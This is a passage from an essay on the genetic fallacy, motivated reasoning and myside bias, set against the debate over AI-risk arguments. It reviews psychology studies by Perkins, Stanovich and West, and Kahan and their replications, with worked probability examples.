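No one could measure these things as neatly as the invented figures suggest, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The worse listeners are at judging arguments, the more attention they should pay to who believes the claim. Even a fairly good judge, fooled only one time in ten, should take the cult-like following seriously. So Gray and Cegłowski can both be giving good advice, to listeners of different ability.

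Listeners don't know how well they can judge arguments, and people who are easily fooled may be the least likely to notice. Ability also varies with the subject. Alexander trusts himself on most questions but not on ancient history. Someone may be able to check a claim about how programs are trained but not one about how superhumanly intelligent minds would behave.

A listener needs less talent to check an argument one step at a time than to judge a long speech as a whole. MIRI's reply quotes Yudkowsky's advice to state ideas so plainly that people can write them on a whiteboard and point to what is wrong. He also likes to ask how someone would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, because the question removes practical details that can hide how vague a proposal is. Checking each step works only for the steps that people manage to state this precisely.

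The example also assumes that the argument's following affects the odds only through the quality of the argument. A close-knit group might pass on every good point in favour of its belief and never mention the objections. An outsider could then understand the argument perfectly and still not know the evidence against it. Sempere's observation that people who doubt AI risk seldom spend years writing against it suggests a similar gap in the evidence, which could exist even if everyone were honest.

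A listener can't check every premise by thinking. If an argument relies on a reported experiment, its strength depends partly on whether the person reporting it is reliable. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reports two experiments in which people roughly multiplied the reliability of the source by the strength of the content, as probability theory predicts. A reliable source strengthened a good report more than a poor one.

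### When the origin of a belief matters

People commit the genetic fallacy when they treat a belief's origin as settling whether it is true. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). When Western governments considered smoking bans, cigarette companies pointed out that Nazi Germany had been the first country to ban smoking in public. Researchers have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, so it makes no difference that the Nazis also thought so.

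People usually reason less crudely than that. *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) reports three experiments on arguments that condemn an idea because Hitler favoured it. Participants' judgments changed with the factors that should matter according to probability theory.

How a belief arose can be good evidence of whether it is true. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of the belief that the cat is on the mat, which we have excellent reason to accept if it comes from someone with good eyesight who looked at the mat in daylight. Discrediting a belief by its origin is harder. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but this normally means that the beliefs it produces don't depend on the truth, not that they tend to be false. A toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions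 is still right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false because of its origin, a critic would need to trace it to a process that is wrong much more often than right, such as a teenager's determination to reject everything their parents think.

If someone would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Listeners who discover this should return to the probability they assigned before they learned of that person's belief. That prior may be tiny for a very specific prophecy, but the discovery is not a reason to lower it further.

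Klement describes one situation in which motives bear directly on an argument. If someone argues that a claim must be true because its truth best explains why so many people believe it, a critic may reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. That reply undermines the argument without refuting the claim. Gray briefly makes an argument of this type. He says that if people insist on judging by appearances, AI risk looks respectable, and he cites scientists such as Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Geoffrey Hinton. A sceptic can fairly ask what led these scientists to worry, or name other experts. For example, the MIRI newsletter that announced Gray's reply also reported that JASON, a group of scientific advisers, had told the US Department of Defense that claims of existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed".

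Boudry thinks the origin of a belief matters more than logic textbooks suggest. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and then turns out to have delusions of persecution, people will reasonably stop taking the claim seriously. The CIA could still be listening, but the friend's suspicion was the only evidence. Gray had defended looking at the arguments by citing the familiar joke that someone may really be out to get a paranoid person. Boudry thinks the joke is funny because it is absurd. He thinks a belief's origin becomes irrelevant only if there is "rock-solid" independent justification for the belief.

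Yudkowsky's position is closer to Boudry's than the dispute might suggest. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he recalls that the chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have since thoroughly confirmed the structure. But without such clear evidence, Yudkowsky says, people should consider where an idea came from and distrust someone with suspect motives who can offer no argument beyond their own authority. The case for catastrophe from AI consists of arguments that anyone can examine, but no experiment has confirmed its conclusion as experiments confirmed the structure of benzene. Its origins therefore deserve some weight from people who cannot fully judge the arguments.

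### Accusations of bias

Yudkowsky also worried about what people do with their knowledge of psychology. He once told his mother how overconfident experts are, and hastily added that she must apply this to herself too. She replied that she was going to use it all the time. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, on Read the Sequences, gives another example. Yudkowsky told a man about research suggesting that skilled arguers are good at defending their prejudices. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without pointing out any flaw. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", one that a person can use against any conclusion.

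Cegłowski's warning that believers in superintelligence can out-argue their listeners is open to the same misuse. A listener could take a weak defence as evidence that the believers are wrong and a strong one as evidence that they are dangerously clever, so nothing they said could count in their favour. Yudkowsky accepts much of the psychology behind the warning. He thinks that having too many ready arguments against unwelcome ideas is one of the main ways mentally agile people end up believing stupid things. But he objects to citing this instead of finding the mistake in an argument.

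### Motives on every side

People who warn about AI may have motives besides accuracy. Fear makes some people quick to see threats. A post on the Blog of the APA describes a theory that human brains evolved to detect other beings too readily, because missing a real enemy did more harm than a false alarm. If so, people might also be too quick to see intentions in a machine. Warning of a great danger can bring status, and organisations that study the danger need funding. MIRI employed Gray when he defended its field against Cegłowski. People may also not want to disagree with friends who share the worry.

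Sceptics have their own reasons to be biased. It is comforting to think that a danger is imaginary, because then nobody has to do anything about it. People who sell AI would lose money if governments restricted it. An engineer who has spent a career building AI may find it painful to think the work could end in disaster. A commentator known for criticising technological hype would be embarrassed to admit that some of it was justified.

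The motives of AI companies that warn about their own products are harder to judge. A warning that a system might become dangerously powerful also advertises it as powerful. Rules that require expensive safety tests may benefit a large company, because smaller competitors are less able to afford the tests. But warnings can also frighten customers and encourage governments to impose rules the company doesn't want. A company could both sincerely believe in the danger and hope to profit from the response.

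*Comparative Bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that biases often push in both directions on the same question, including existential risk. People tend to assume that most others are biased against their own view. Listing or counting the motives on each side doesn't show which are stronger, since one large financial interest could outweigh several small social ones.

A motive does make a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose a listener who gives some danger a 10 per cent probability hears a company warn about it. If the company had nothing to gain, it might issue the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 9 per cent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and the listener's probability would rise to about 53 per cent. A company that wants publicity might still issue the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, but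 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the probability would rise only to about 14 per cent. The listener would still have no reason to go below 10 per cent. The same calculation applies to a company that profits from saying its product is safe.

These figures apply to a warning given without evidence. If the company publishes its experiments, other people can repeat them, and its motives matter mainly as a reason to check carefully. Klement makes a similar point about a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. If she worked under pressure to publish, she has less reason to trust her feeling that the proof is sound and should check it again.

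## Whether intelligent people favour their own side less

Finding mistakes in an argument takes both the skill to spot them and the inclination to look. Intelligence helps with the skill. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether it also makes people search as hard for mistakes in arguments they agree with as in arguments they reject. The main experiments used topics such as abortion, university fees and second-hand smoke, not AI. They measured myside bias, usually without trying to separate the effect of what people wanted to be true from the effect of what they already believed.

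### Arguments for and against one's own view

In *Learning to reason* (2019), David Perkins describes one of the experiments he ran in the 1980s. Twenty high-school pupils gave a quick yes or no to a question about a social or political issue, then had 15 minutes to write down their thoughts. Their instructions were to show good thinking about the issue, not to persuade anyone. On average they gave 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other.

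Perkins also gave the pupils a short vocabulary test as a measure of intelligence. Pupils with higher scores gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53) but no more for the other side (−0.18, which could easily be chance in so small a group). He found the same pattern among 99 college, law and education students, with correlations of 0.37 and −0.08. The pattern did not appear in another sample of 36 high-school pupils, and he could not explain why.

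Perkins concluded that more intelligent people were somewhat more biased, because they used their intelligence to support their own case. Whether they were more biased depends on how one measures bias. Suppose one pupil lists three arguments for her own side and one against, while another lists six for and one against. The second list is more lopsided, but it includes as many opposing arguments as the first, so the second pupil may be more fluent rather than more biased.

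In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), Maggie Toplak and Stanovich asked 112 undergraduates for arguments for and against their positions on three issues. One was whether students, who were paying about $3,500 a year in tuition, should pay the full $12,000 that their education cost. The students gave more arguments for their own side, but the size of this bias did not correlate with cognitive ability. Unlike Perkins's pupils, they knew from the start that they had to argue both sides, which may be why the abler ones did not favour their own side more.

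In a 2005 study, Stanovich and colleagues asked people to explain a social problem, such as why criminals reoffend, and then to argue for and against their own explanation. People of high and low intelligence used the different types of argument in very similar proportions.

### Judging other people's evidence

Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. According to *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, people with better verbal ability reasoned better about both kinds, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to criticise the second kind more harshly.

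Intelligent people can be better at finding flaws in studies and still favour their own side as much as anyone else. In a hypothetical example, an average reader finds two flaws in a study he likes and four in one he dislikes, while a more intelligent reader finds four in a study she likes and six in one she dislikes. She is the better critic, but both readers find two more flaws in the study they dislike.

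Stanovich and Richard West found a similar result when they asked students to grade other students' arguments about abortion. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally good. The graders still preferred arguments for their own side, and they preferred one-sided arguments to balanced ones. Neither preference was more common among those with lower IQs.

Stanovich and West also looked for biases that come from people's own lives. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept that alcohol carries health risks. More religious people were more likely to think that religion makes people honest. People who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorism. As with the coffee drinkers, if intelligence protects against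 these biases, the gap between the groups' answers should narrow as ability rises.

In a 2007 paper, Stanovich and West reported eight such comparisons, using 1,484 university students, and found "very little evidence" that higher-ability students were less biased. The later review counts 15 positions on which they had found a myside bias. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability half of the students than in the lower-ability half on any of the 15.

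These gaps don't prove that anyone reasoned badly, since a religious person, for example, may know many honest believers and so start from a different prior. But the results count against the hope that intelligence will lead people on opposite sides to agree. They also give little support to Cegłowski's suspicion that intelligent people are especially prone to fooling themselves, since that would require a larger bias in the more intelligent group.

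### The dangerous car

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports another experiment, in which people judged a policy without seeing a case they might have compared it with. One group read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the department was considering a ban. Participants said on a six-point scale whether the United States should ban the sale of the car, and whether the car should be allowed on American streets like any other.

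A second group read the same story with the countries reversed. The dangerous vehicle was now the Ford Explorer, and Germany's transport department was considering the ban. The crash figures were real figures for the Explorer.

| | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Support for banning a car was 27 percentage points lower when the car was American, although the danger was identical. Participants who scored above average on the measure of ability showed as much bias as those who scored below average.

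Some of the 27-point difference could arise because Americans feel entitled to an opinion about American roads but reluctant to tell Germany what to do about its own, rather than from loyalty to Ford. Even so, there is no sign that more intelligent participants treated the two cases more alike.

No participant read both versions, so none could notice an inconsistency in their own answers. People are usually in the same position outside experiments. Someone who reads an alarming forecast about AI doesn't usually get a matching forecast, with equally good evidence, that AI will be harmless, so she would have to imagine one to make the comparison.

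### When people know they must set a belief aside

Abler people do show less bias in some experiments. In one kind of task, people read two statements and decide whether a conclusion follows from them:

1. All things that are smoked are good for the health.
2. Cigarettes are smoked.
3. Therefore, cigarettes are good for the health.

The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. Many people get such problems wrong because they let what they already know, in this case about cigarettes, affect their judgment of the logic. People with higher cognitive ability make this mistake less often.

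Stanovich and his colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. In the cigarette problem, the experimenters tell people to assume that both statements are true, even if they seem false, and stress that this is very important. In the abortion task, they ask people to grade some students' thinking and never mention the graders' own opinions. Judging the logic of the cigarette argument requires decoupling, which means holding a false statement in mind while suppressing the familiar truth. This takes mental effort, and more intelligent people can sustain it for longer. But intelligence helps only if they realise they need to decouple, and an intelligence test doesn't measure whether someone will notice this unprompted.

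On this account, intelligent people are better able to set their opinions aside but often don't do so. The account fits the evidence well, but it rests on a rough comparison. The cigarette problem differs from the abortion task in more than its instructions, because it has a definite right answer and few people care deeply about the result. A better test would give everyone the same controversial question and tell only half of them to set their opinions aside. If Stanovich is right, more intelligent people should be less biased only in that half.

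Perkins did something close to this with his 20 pupils. After they had finished writing, an interviewer pressed each one to develop the case further, using general prompts that gave no hints about the topic. The pupils added an average of 4.9 arguments for the opposing side, seven times as many as they had first given, and close to half of their arguments were now for that side. The correlation between intelligence and the number of arguments for the opposing side rose from −0.18 to 0.40. Stanovich's explanation predicts a rise, but with so few pupils this one could be chance.

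Only three of the 20 pupils switched sides after finding these arguments. The more intelligent pupils were less likely to change their position or their confidence, and if anything tended to end up more confident. That may have been reasonable if they had found good answers to the objections, but we can't tell from Perkins's count of arguments whether they had.

A prompt also has to be specific. When Perkins simply asked another 20 pupils for as many reasons as possible on both sides, the average number of arguments they gave for the opposing side rose only from 0.8 to 2.0. Kunda's question about the opposite result is more specific.

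Pupils can be taught, to some extent, to look for reasons against their own positions. Perkins's team designed a course of 16 lessons in which high-school pupils practised this, and it raised the number of opposing arguments they gave from 1.2 to 2.3. Two of the classes differed in average IQ but gained about equally. A year of law school produced no reliable gain. Pupils in a debate class, who might have to argue either side in a competition, got better only at defending the side they agreed with.

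### Seeing bias in other people

People who don't notice their own bias may still be quick to notice it in others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. They measure it by describing a bias and asking people to rate how prone they and others are to it. Someone who rates others at 5 and herself at 3 has a blind spot of 2 points.

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, compared the size of people's blind spots with several measures of how well they think, including self-reported university entrance scores and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but the right answer is 5. Stanovich and West (2014) point out in *What intelligence tests miss*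 that large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got this problem wrong.

West and his colleagues found that people who scored higher on these measures had larger blind spots, meaning they were more inclined to think themselves less biased than others. They also noted that most other biases are less common among abler people or unrelated to ability. Jonah Lehrer's New Yorker article "Why smart people are stupid" nevertheless took the larger blind spots to mean that clever people are more prone to bias.

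An intelligent person who claims to be less biased than average is often partly right. She will probably do better than most people on probability puzzles, but the evidence from students gives her no good reason to think she is fairer to opinions she dislikes. Morewedge, McCormick and colleagues developed a questionnaire that reliably measures the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, and found that this tendency is distinct from intelligence.

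In the argument about AI, a worried programmer and a sceptical professor may each know the research on bias and see bias in the other. Their intelligence gives neither of them much reason to trust their impression that they are the fair-minded one.

### The puzzle of open-minded thinking

Scores for "actively open-minded thinking" have repeatedly failed to predict myside bias, even though the idea began as a remedy for it. Psychologists measure this kind of thinking with a questionnaire about whether a person reflects before deciding, tolerates ambiguity and welcomes evidence against their favourite beliefs. People who score well do better on most tests of rational thinking. In 2007 experiments with 1,484 students, Stanovich and West also found that myside bias was largely independent of thinking dispositions.

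Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, tested the link again outside the university, in two studies of people recruited online. In the first, Democrats and Republicans judged whether political statements were true. In the second, people who favoured or opposed COVID-19 vaccines judged statements about the vaccines. Each statement was either true or false, so accuracy was easy to score. To learn why people went wrong, the researchers separated three things: how well a person tells true statements from false ones, how readily that person accepts statements in general, and how much more readily they accept statements that suit their own side.

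To see why the separation matters, suppose two Democrats each read 400 political statements, 100 of each kind in the table. Both accept a statement on weaker grounds if it suits their party, and they do so by the same margin. But the second reader is better at telling true statements from false ones.

| Statements accepted, out of 100 | Weaker judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits own party | 84 | 93 |
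| False, suits own party | 50 | 31 |
| True, suits the other party | 50 | 69 |
| False, suits the other party | 16 | 7 |

The better judge believes fewer falsehoods of either kind, and the gap between how she treats the two parties has shrunk from 34 statements to 24. Better judgment therefore protects her from some of the effects of her double standard. The double standard itself is as large as before, in the sense that a statement from the other party still has to seem more convincing by the same margin before she accepts it.

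Hubeny and colleagues found in both studies that people who scored well on cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking were better at telling true statements from false ones. But neither score was reliably related to myside bias, even though that bias explained a good deal about who believed the false statements. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that open-minded thinkers would show less myside bias. Self-esteem, intellectual humility, narcissism and the need to belong didn't reliably predict the bias either.

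One possible explanation is that the questionnaire measures people's opinions about how one should think. Someone can sincerely agree that people should welcome contrary evidence, yet dismiss an article that contradicts him because he sees it as a bad article and not as contrary evidence. West and his colleagues found that people who score higher on open-minded thinking also have larger blind spots, which fits this explanation.

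Stanovich and West suggested a more unusual explanation, that beliefs spread from person to person somewhat as genes do, and that some spread because they are good at surviving. A belief that leads people to reject criticism would last, whatever their intelligence or temperament. The strength of the bias would then depend more on the belief than on the person.

Some of Perkins's results are compatible with this. He asked 39 adults to write about a nuclear weapons freeze and about a difficult decision in their own lives, such as whether to change jobs. On the freeze, 71 per cent of their arguments supported the side they took, compared with 56 per cent on the personal decision. But Perkins had advertised for people facing a hard decision, so he would have expected them to see both sides.

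If bias depends more on the belief than on the person, asking whether worried people are clever or open-minded is a poor way to find out whether they are biased about AI. It would be more useful to know how strongly they hold the belief and how it changes when they meet good evidence against it. The same goes for people who are sure the danger is imaginary.

### How far the student evidence reaches

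Most of the experiments used university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, so any relationship between ability and bias is harder to detect. Suppose that IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points in the population but only 9 at a university. A correlation of 0.20 between IQ and avoiding myside bias in the population would shrink to about 0.12 among the students. If the researchers then split the students into an upper and a lower half, the correlation would fall to about 0.10, because the split treats a student just above the middle the same as one at the top.

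An effect of that size is easy to miss. With 112 students, as in the 2003 experiment, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.10 or more in either direction. Chance mattered much less in the large 2007 sample, but it takes many more people to compare the gap between smokers and non-smokers at two levels of ability than to measure the gap itself.

Stanovich and his colleagues acknowledge that a narrow range of ability weakens correlations, but reply that several of the correlations were zero, not just low. A narrow range doesn't remove a correlation entirely, so a true correlation of any size should have been detectable across so many experiments. This is therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't strongly protect students against myside bias, but weaker evidence that it doesn't protect them at all.

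A broader sample does make a difference for other kinds of reasoning. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35 in and around Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. They combined ten cognitive ability tests into one measure and three rationality tests into another, using a statistical method that removes much of the error in the individual tests. The two measures correlated at 0.54, which means they shared about 29 per cent of their variation. This correlation is well above the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich gives for single tasks.

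This doesn't show that intelligence protects people from favouring their own side, because the rationality tests contained nothing on which people took sides. Two of the tests were mainly about probability. For example, people were asked whether Linda, whose description suggests a feminist, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. (She must be at least as likely to be a bank teller.) In the third, people chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Burgoyne and colleagues mention myside bias as an exception to the usual link between rationality and ability.

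They also dropped a fourth test, in which people estimated the chance that a patient had a disease after a positive result. People who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers on this one, even though it gave them no side to favour.

The student experiments are least informative about the exceptional programmers and philosophers Cegłowski had in mind. Even the "lower-ability" participants had got into university, and presumably few of the others were as exceptional as the people he meant. Hubeny and colleagues studied a wider range of people, but measured cognitive reflection, not intelligence as a whole. A fairer test of his suspicion would take people ranging from early school-leavers to leading scientists and give them all the same arguments for and against an opinion they already held.

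## Whether skill with numbers makes political bias worse

The student experiments gave little support to Cegłowski's suspicion of clever people. The best-known evidence that ability makes bias worse comes from an experiment that Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and three colleagues ran in 2013 on 1,111 American adults, a far more varied group than a class of undergraduates. They reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) that Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what the same figures showed, and that those who were good with numbers disagreed the most. Psychologists call this pattern "motivated numeracy".

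### A table that misleads at first glance

Each participant read about one study and saw its results in a table of four numbers. In one version, medical researchers had given some patients a new cream for skin rashes, left others untreated, and counted how many in each group had got better or worse after two weeks.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
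| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

The largest number, 223, stands out. Some people compare it with the 75 users who got worse, and others with the 107 non-users who got better. Either way, the cream seems to work. But the comparison with 75 ignores the untreated patients, most of whom got better on their own, and the comparison with 107 ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without. The correct method is to work out what share of each group got better:

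with the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8 per cent

without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6 per cent

The patients who used the cream did worse than those who left their rashes alone.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did help. Two more versions were about cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public, with one column for cities where crime had fallen and another for cities where it had risen. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that the quick answer was wrong in all four versions. For example, if the table showed that the ban went with less crime, a hasty reader would think it went with more.

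The participants also took a short numeracy test of word problems, some with tempting wrong answers. Overall, 59 per cent of participants misread their table, which is worse than chance. In the top tenth for numeracy, three quarters got the skin cream question right, with no real difference between parties, but only 57 per cent got the gun ban question right.

Politics accounted for much of that drop. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who had solved seven of the numeracy problems with partisans who had solved three. Among the more numerate, people whose side the correct answer favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose side it went against. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the evidence that numeracy makes bias worse, but its margin of error was 16 points either way,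 so the true difference could have been quite small.

### Protecting one's place in a group

Kahan and colleagues found that partisans who are good with numbers disagree with each other about political facts more than other partisans do. If these disputes arose because many people don't understand the science, which is a common explanation, partisans who are good with numbers should agree more, because they can see what the data show. Kahan and colleagues explain the result by identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning in which people steer their beliefs towards those of the group they belong to.

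An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate. But if her friends and colleagues reject it, she could lose their trust, and perhaps work. It therefore makes sense for her, as an individual, to believe what they believe. When everyone does this, society is slower to recognise a danger to all its members.

People are more likely to use their numeracy when they dislike what the table first seems to show. Suppose a liberal Democrat glances at the figures and gets the impression that the gun ban increased crime. She finds this unwelcome and looks harder. If she is numerate, she notices that the groups differ in size, works out the shares and reaches the correct answer, which is that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. Another liberal, equally numerate, sees a version in which the hasty reading favours the ban. He is content with that reading, so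 he doesn't check it and gets the answer wrong, as most less numerate liberals do.

On this account, numerate people need not care more than others about their side being right. In a hypothetical group, everyone rechecks their quick answer three times in four when it is unwelcome, but only one time in four when it is welcome. Rechecking leads 80 per cent of the group's numerate people to the correct answer, but only 20 per cent of the rest.

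| Share who answer correctly | Numerate | Less numerate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer unwelcome | 60% | 15% |
| Quick answer welcome | 20% | 5% |
| Gap | 40 points | 10 points |

Both groups have the same double standard about when to make an effort, but the gap is wider among the numerate because their effort more often succeeds. The numerate are also right more often in both cases. In the real experiment, numeracy made little difference when the correct answer was unwelcome, but Kahan and colleagues don't report that it lowered accuracy. Their result is therefore weaker than Cegłowski's claim in one respect. It suggests that ability can drive clever people on opposite sides further apart, but not that clever people believe more falsehoods than everyone else.

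Kahan and colleagues also say that the conditions for this kind of reasoning are rare. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation, and people who understand science well probably use that understanding to get better answers to such questions. By the same logic, a clever person's views on AI risk, whether worried or sceptical, become suspect when they have come to signal membership of a group, as Sempere suspects belief in high risk has in the Bay Area.

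### Attempts to repeat the experiment

In Kahan's experiment, people did better when the correct answer suited their political side, and this advantage was larger among people who were better with numbers. Other researchers have found the advantage many times, but have had much less success in showing that it grows with numeracy.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, reported signs of motivated reasoning in general, but no greater bias among numerate people. The psychologist Mark Brandt argued on Kahan's website that their study revealed little about whether Kahan's original result was real. Only about 1 per cent of the 66 students they tested were conservative, and each student worked through several problems, whereas Kahan's participants had seen only one.

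When Ballarini and Sloman made students consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate students were more likely than the others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. This resembles what Perkins saw when an interviewer pressed his pupils for more arguments.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, counted four earlier attempts to reproduce Kahan's result as successful. Kahan and Peters ran one of these, with 1,596 people, and another, on climate change, had 504 Australian participants. Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people, mostly British, and replaced the gun ban with a strict immigration policy meant to prevent radicalisation. They too found that people read the table better when it suited their values, and they describe this as reproducing the motivated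 numeracy effect. But they found no evidence that numerate people were more polarised, which is the part of Kahan's result that matters here.

Connor and colleagues ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 participants they had planned for, so their experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in bias. They also asked everyone to research the topic online before seeing the table, hoping this would make them reason more carefully. That may have changed how the numerate participants behaved.

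Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same data by choosing different analyses. To guard against this, some now preregister their studies by publishing the plan of analysis before they collect the data. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated Kahan's experiment this way in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Later researchers cite them as having found the political bias, but describe their evidence on numeracy as mixed.

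The bias does not always appear. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read all of them about equally well. This is only weak evidence against Kahan, because there was no bias for numeracy to increase. But it suggests that a topic can divide the parties in public without affecting how their supporters read a table.

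Kahan and Peters's general reply to the failures was that the effect concerns typical citizens, whom small samples of convenient volunteers don't represent. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans through probability sampling, in which researchers select people at random from the whole population instead of relying on whoever signs up. One of the original authors agreed that the sample was representative enough. Each participant read about one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes) and saw a table with Kahan's numbers.

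Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political side. Numerate people also did better, and numeracy helped about as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. A given increase in numeracy raised the share of correct answers by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. On Kahan's account, numeracy should have helped much less with unwelcome answers.

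This is the best single test so far because it addresses the complaint about samples and covers more than one political dispute. Only about 470 people saw each topic, so it is stronger evidence about the five topics together than about any one of them.

In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) reported two further experiments, with 974 and 1,004 people in the United Kingdom. Their political table was about whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. Participants also completed a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, with questions on topics such as tradition and harsh punishment. The researchers mainly compared people with unusually high scores to those with unusually low scores.

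In the second experiment, high scorers read the table correctly 64 per cent of the time when it showed extremism rising and 31 per cent of the time when it showed extremism falling. Low scorers showed the opposite pattern, at 47 and 66 per cent. In the first experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues found no sign that numerate people were more biased towards their own side.

Numerate people lost some of their advantage when the topic was political. In the first experiment, they answered correctly 88.5 per cent of the time about the skin cream, but only 68.3 per cent of the time about prayer rooms. Less numerate people did badly on both. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that numerate people may rely on ready-made opinions when they have them, and so calculate less. This would make their ability less useful in politics without making them more partisan than anyone else.

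The participants then saw the same problem again, with help. In the first experiment, they got a written explanation of the calculation, and their bias shrank only slightly. In the second, the researchers put the percentages into the table next to the counts. High scorers then answered correctly 64 per cent of the time when extremism rose and 62 per cent when it fell, so their bias had almost gone. Low scorers still did somewhat better with the result that suited them. No group saw the problem twice without help, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But people evidently found it harder to favour their own side when the answer was easy to see, which it seldom is in arguments about superintelligence.

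### Different expectations instead of different wishes

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, raised an objection that would apply even if every replication had succeeded. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they expect to be true as well as what they want to be true. If good reasoners rely more on their prior beliefs, they could end up further apart without protecting their political identities.

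Two people can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still rate the same study differently. Anna thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that gun bans reduce crime, and Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. They otherwise agree, and both think that 70 per cent of studies on the subject are sound and always get the right answer, while the other 30 per cent are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. They now read a study which reports that bans reduce crime.

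| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sound study reports this | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Chance that a flawed study reports this | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Probability that this study is sound | 0.56 ÷ 0.71 = 79% | 0.14 ÷ 0.29 = 48% |

Each entry in the first two rows is the chance that a study is of that quality and reports that bans reduce crime. By Bayes' rule, dividing the entry for a sound study by the total gives the probability that the study is sound. Anna trusts the study, while Ben thinks it is probably flawed. Their ratings would have been reversed if the study had reported that bans increase crime. An experimenter who saw only the ratings would conclude that both were favouring their own side, although neither cares what the answer is.

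Anna and Ben both learn from the report. It is about 5.7 times as likely (0.85 ÷ 0.15) if bans reduce crime as if they don't, and this likelihood ratio is the same for both of them. Anna's probability that bans reduce crime rises from 80 to 96 per cent, and Ben's from 20 to 59 per cent.

Kahan's task seems to avoid this problem, because participants have to say what a table shows, not whether the study is any good. The correct reading doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about guns, so Gustafsson and colleagues consider the biased answers irrational, whatever their cause. But it can still be reasonable for people to base how carefully they check on what they expect.

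For example, a reader knows from experience that her first impression of such a table is right 70 per cent of the time, and she expects with 80 per cent probability that the table will show bans reducing crime. If her first impression is that it shows the opposite, the odds that she has read it correctly are:

20/80 × 70/30 = 0.58, or a probability of 37 per cent

If her first impression is the one she expected, the odds are:

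80/20 × 70/30 = 9.3, or a probability of 90 per cent

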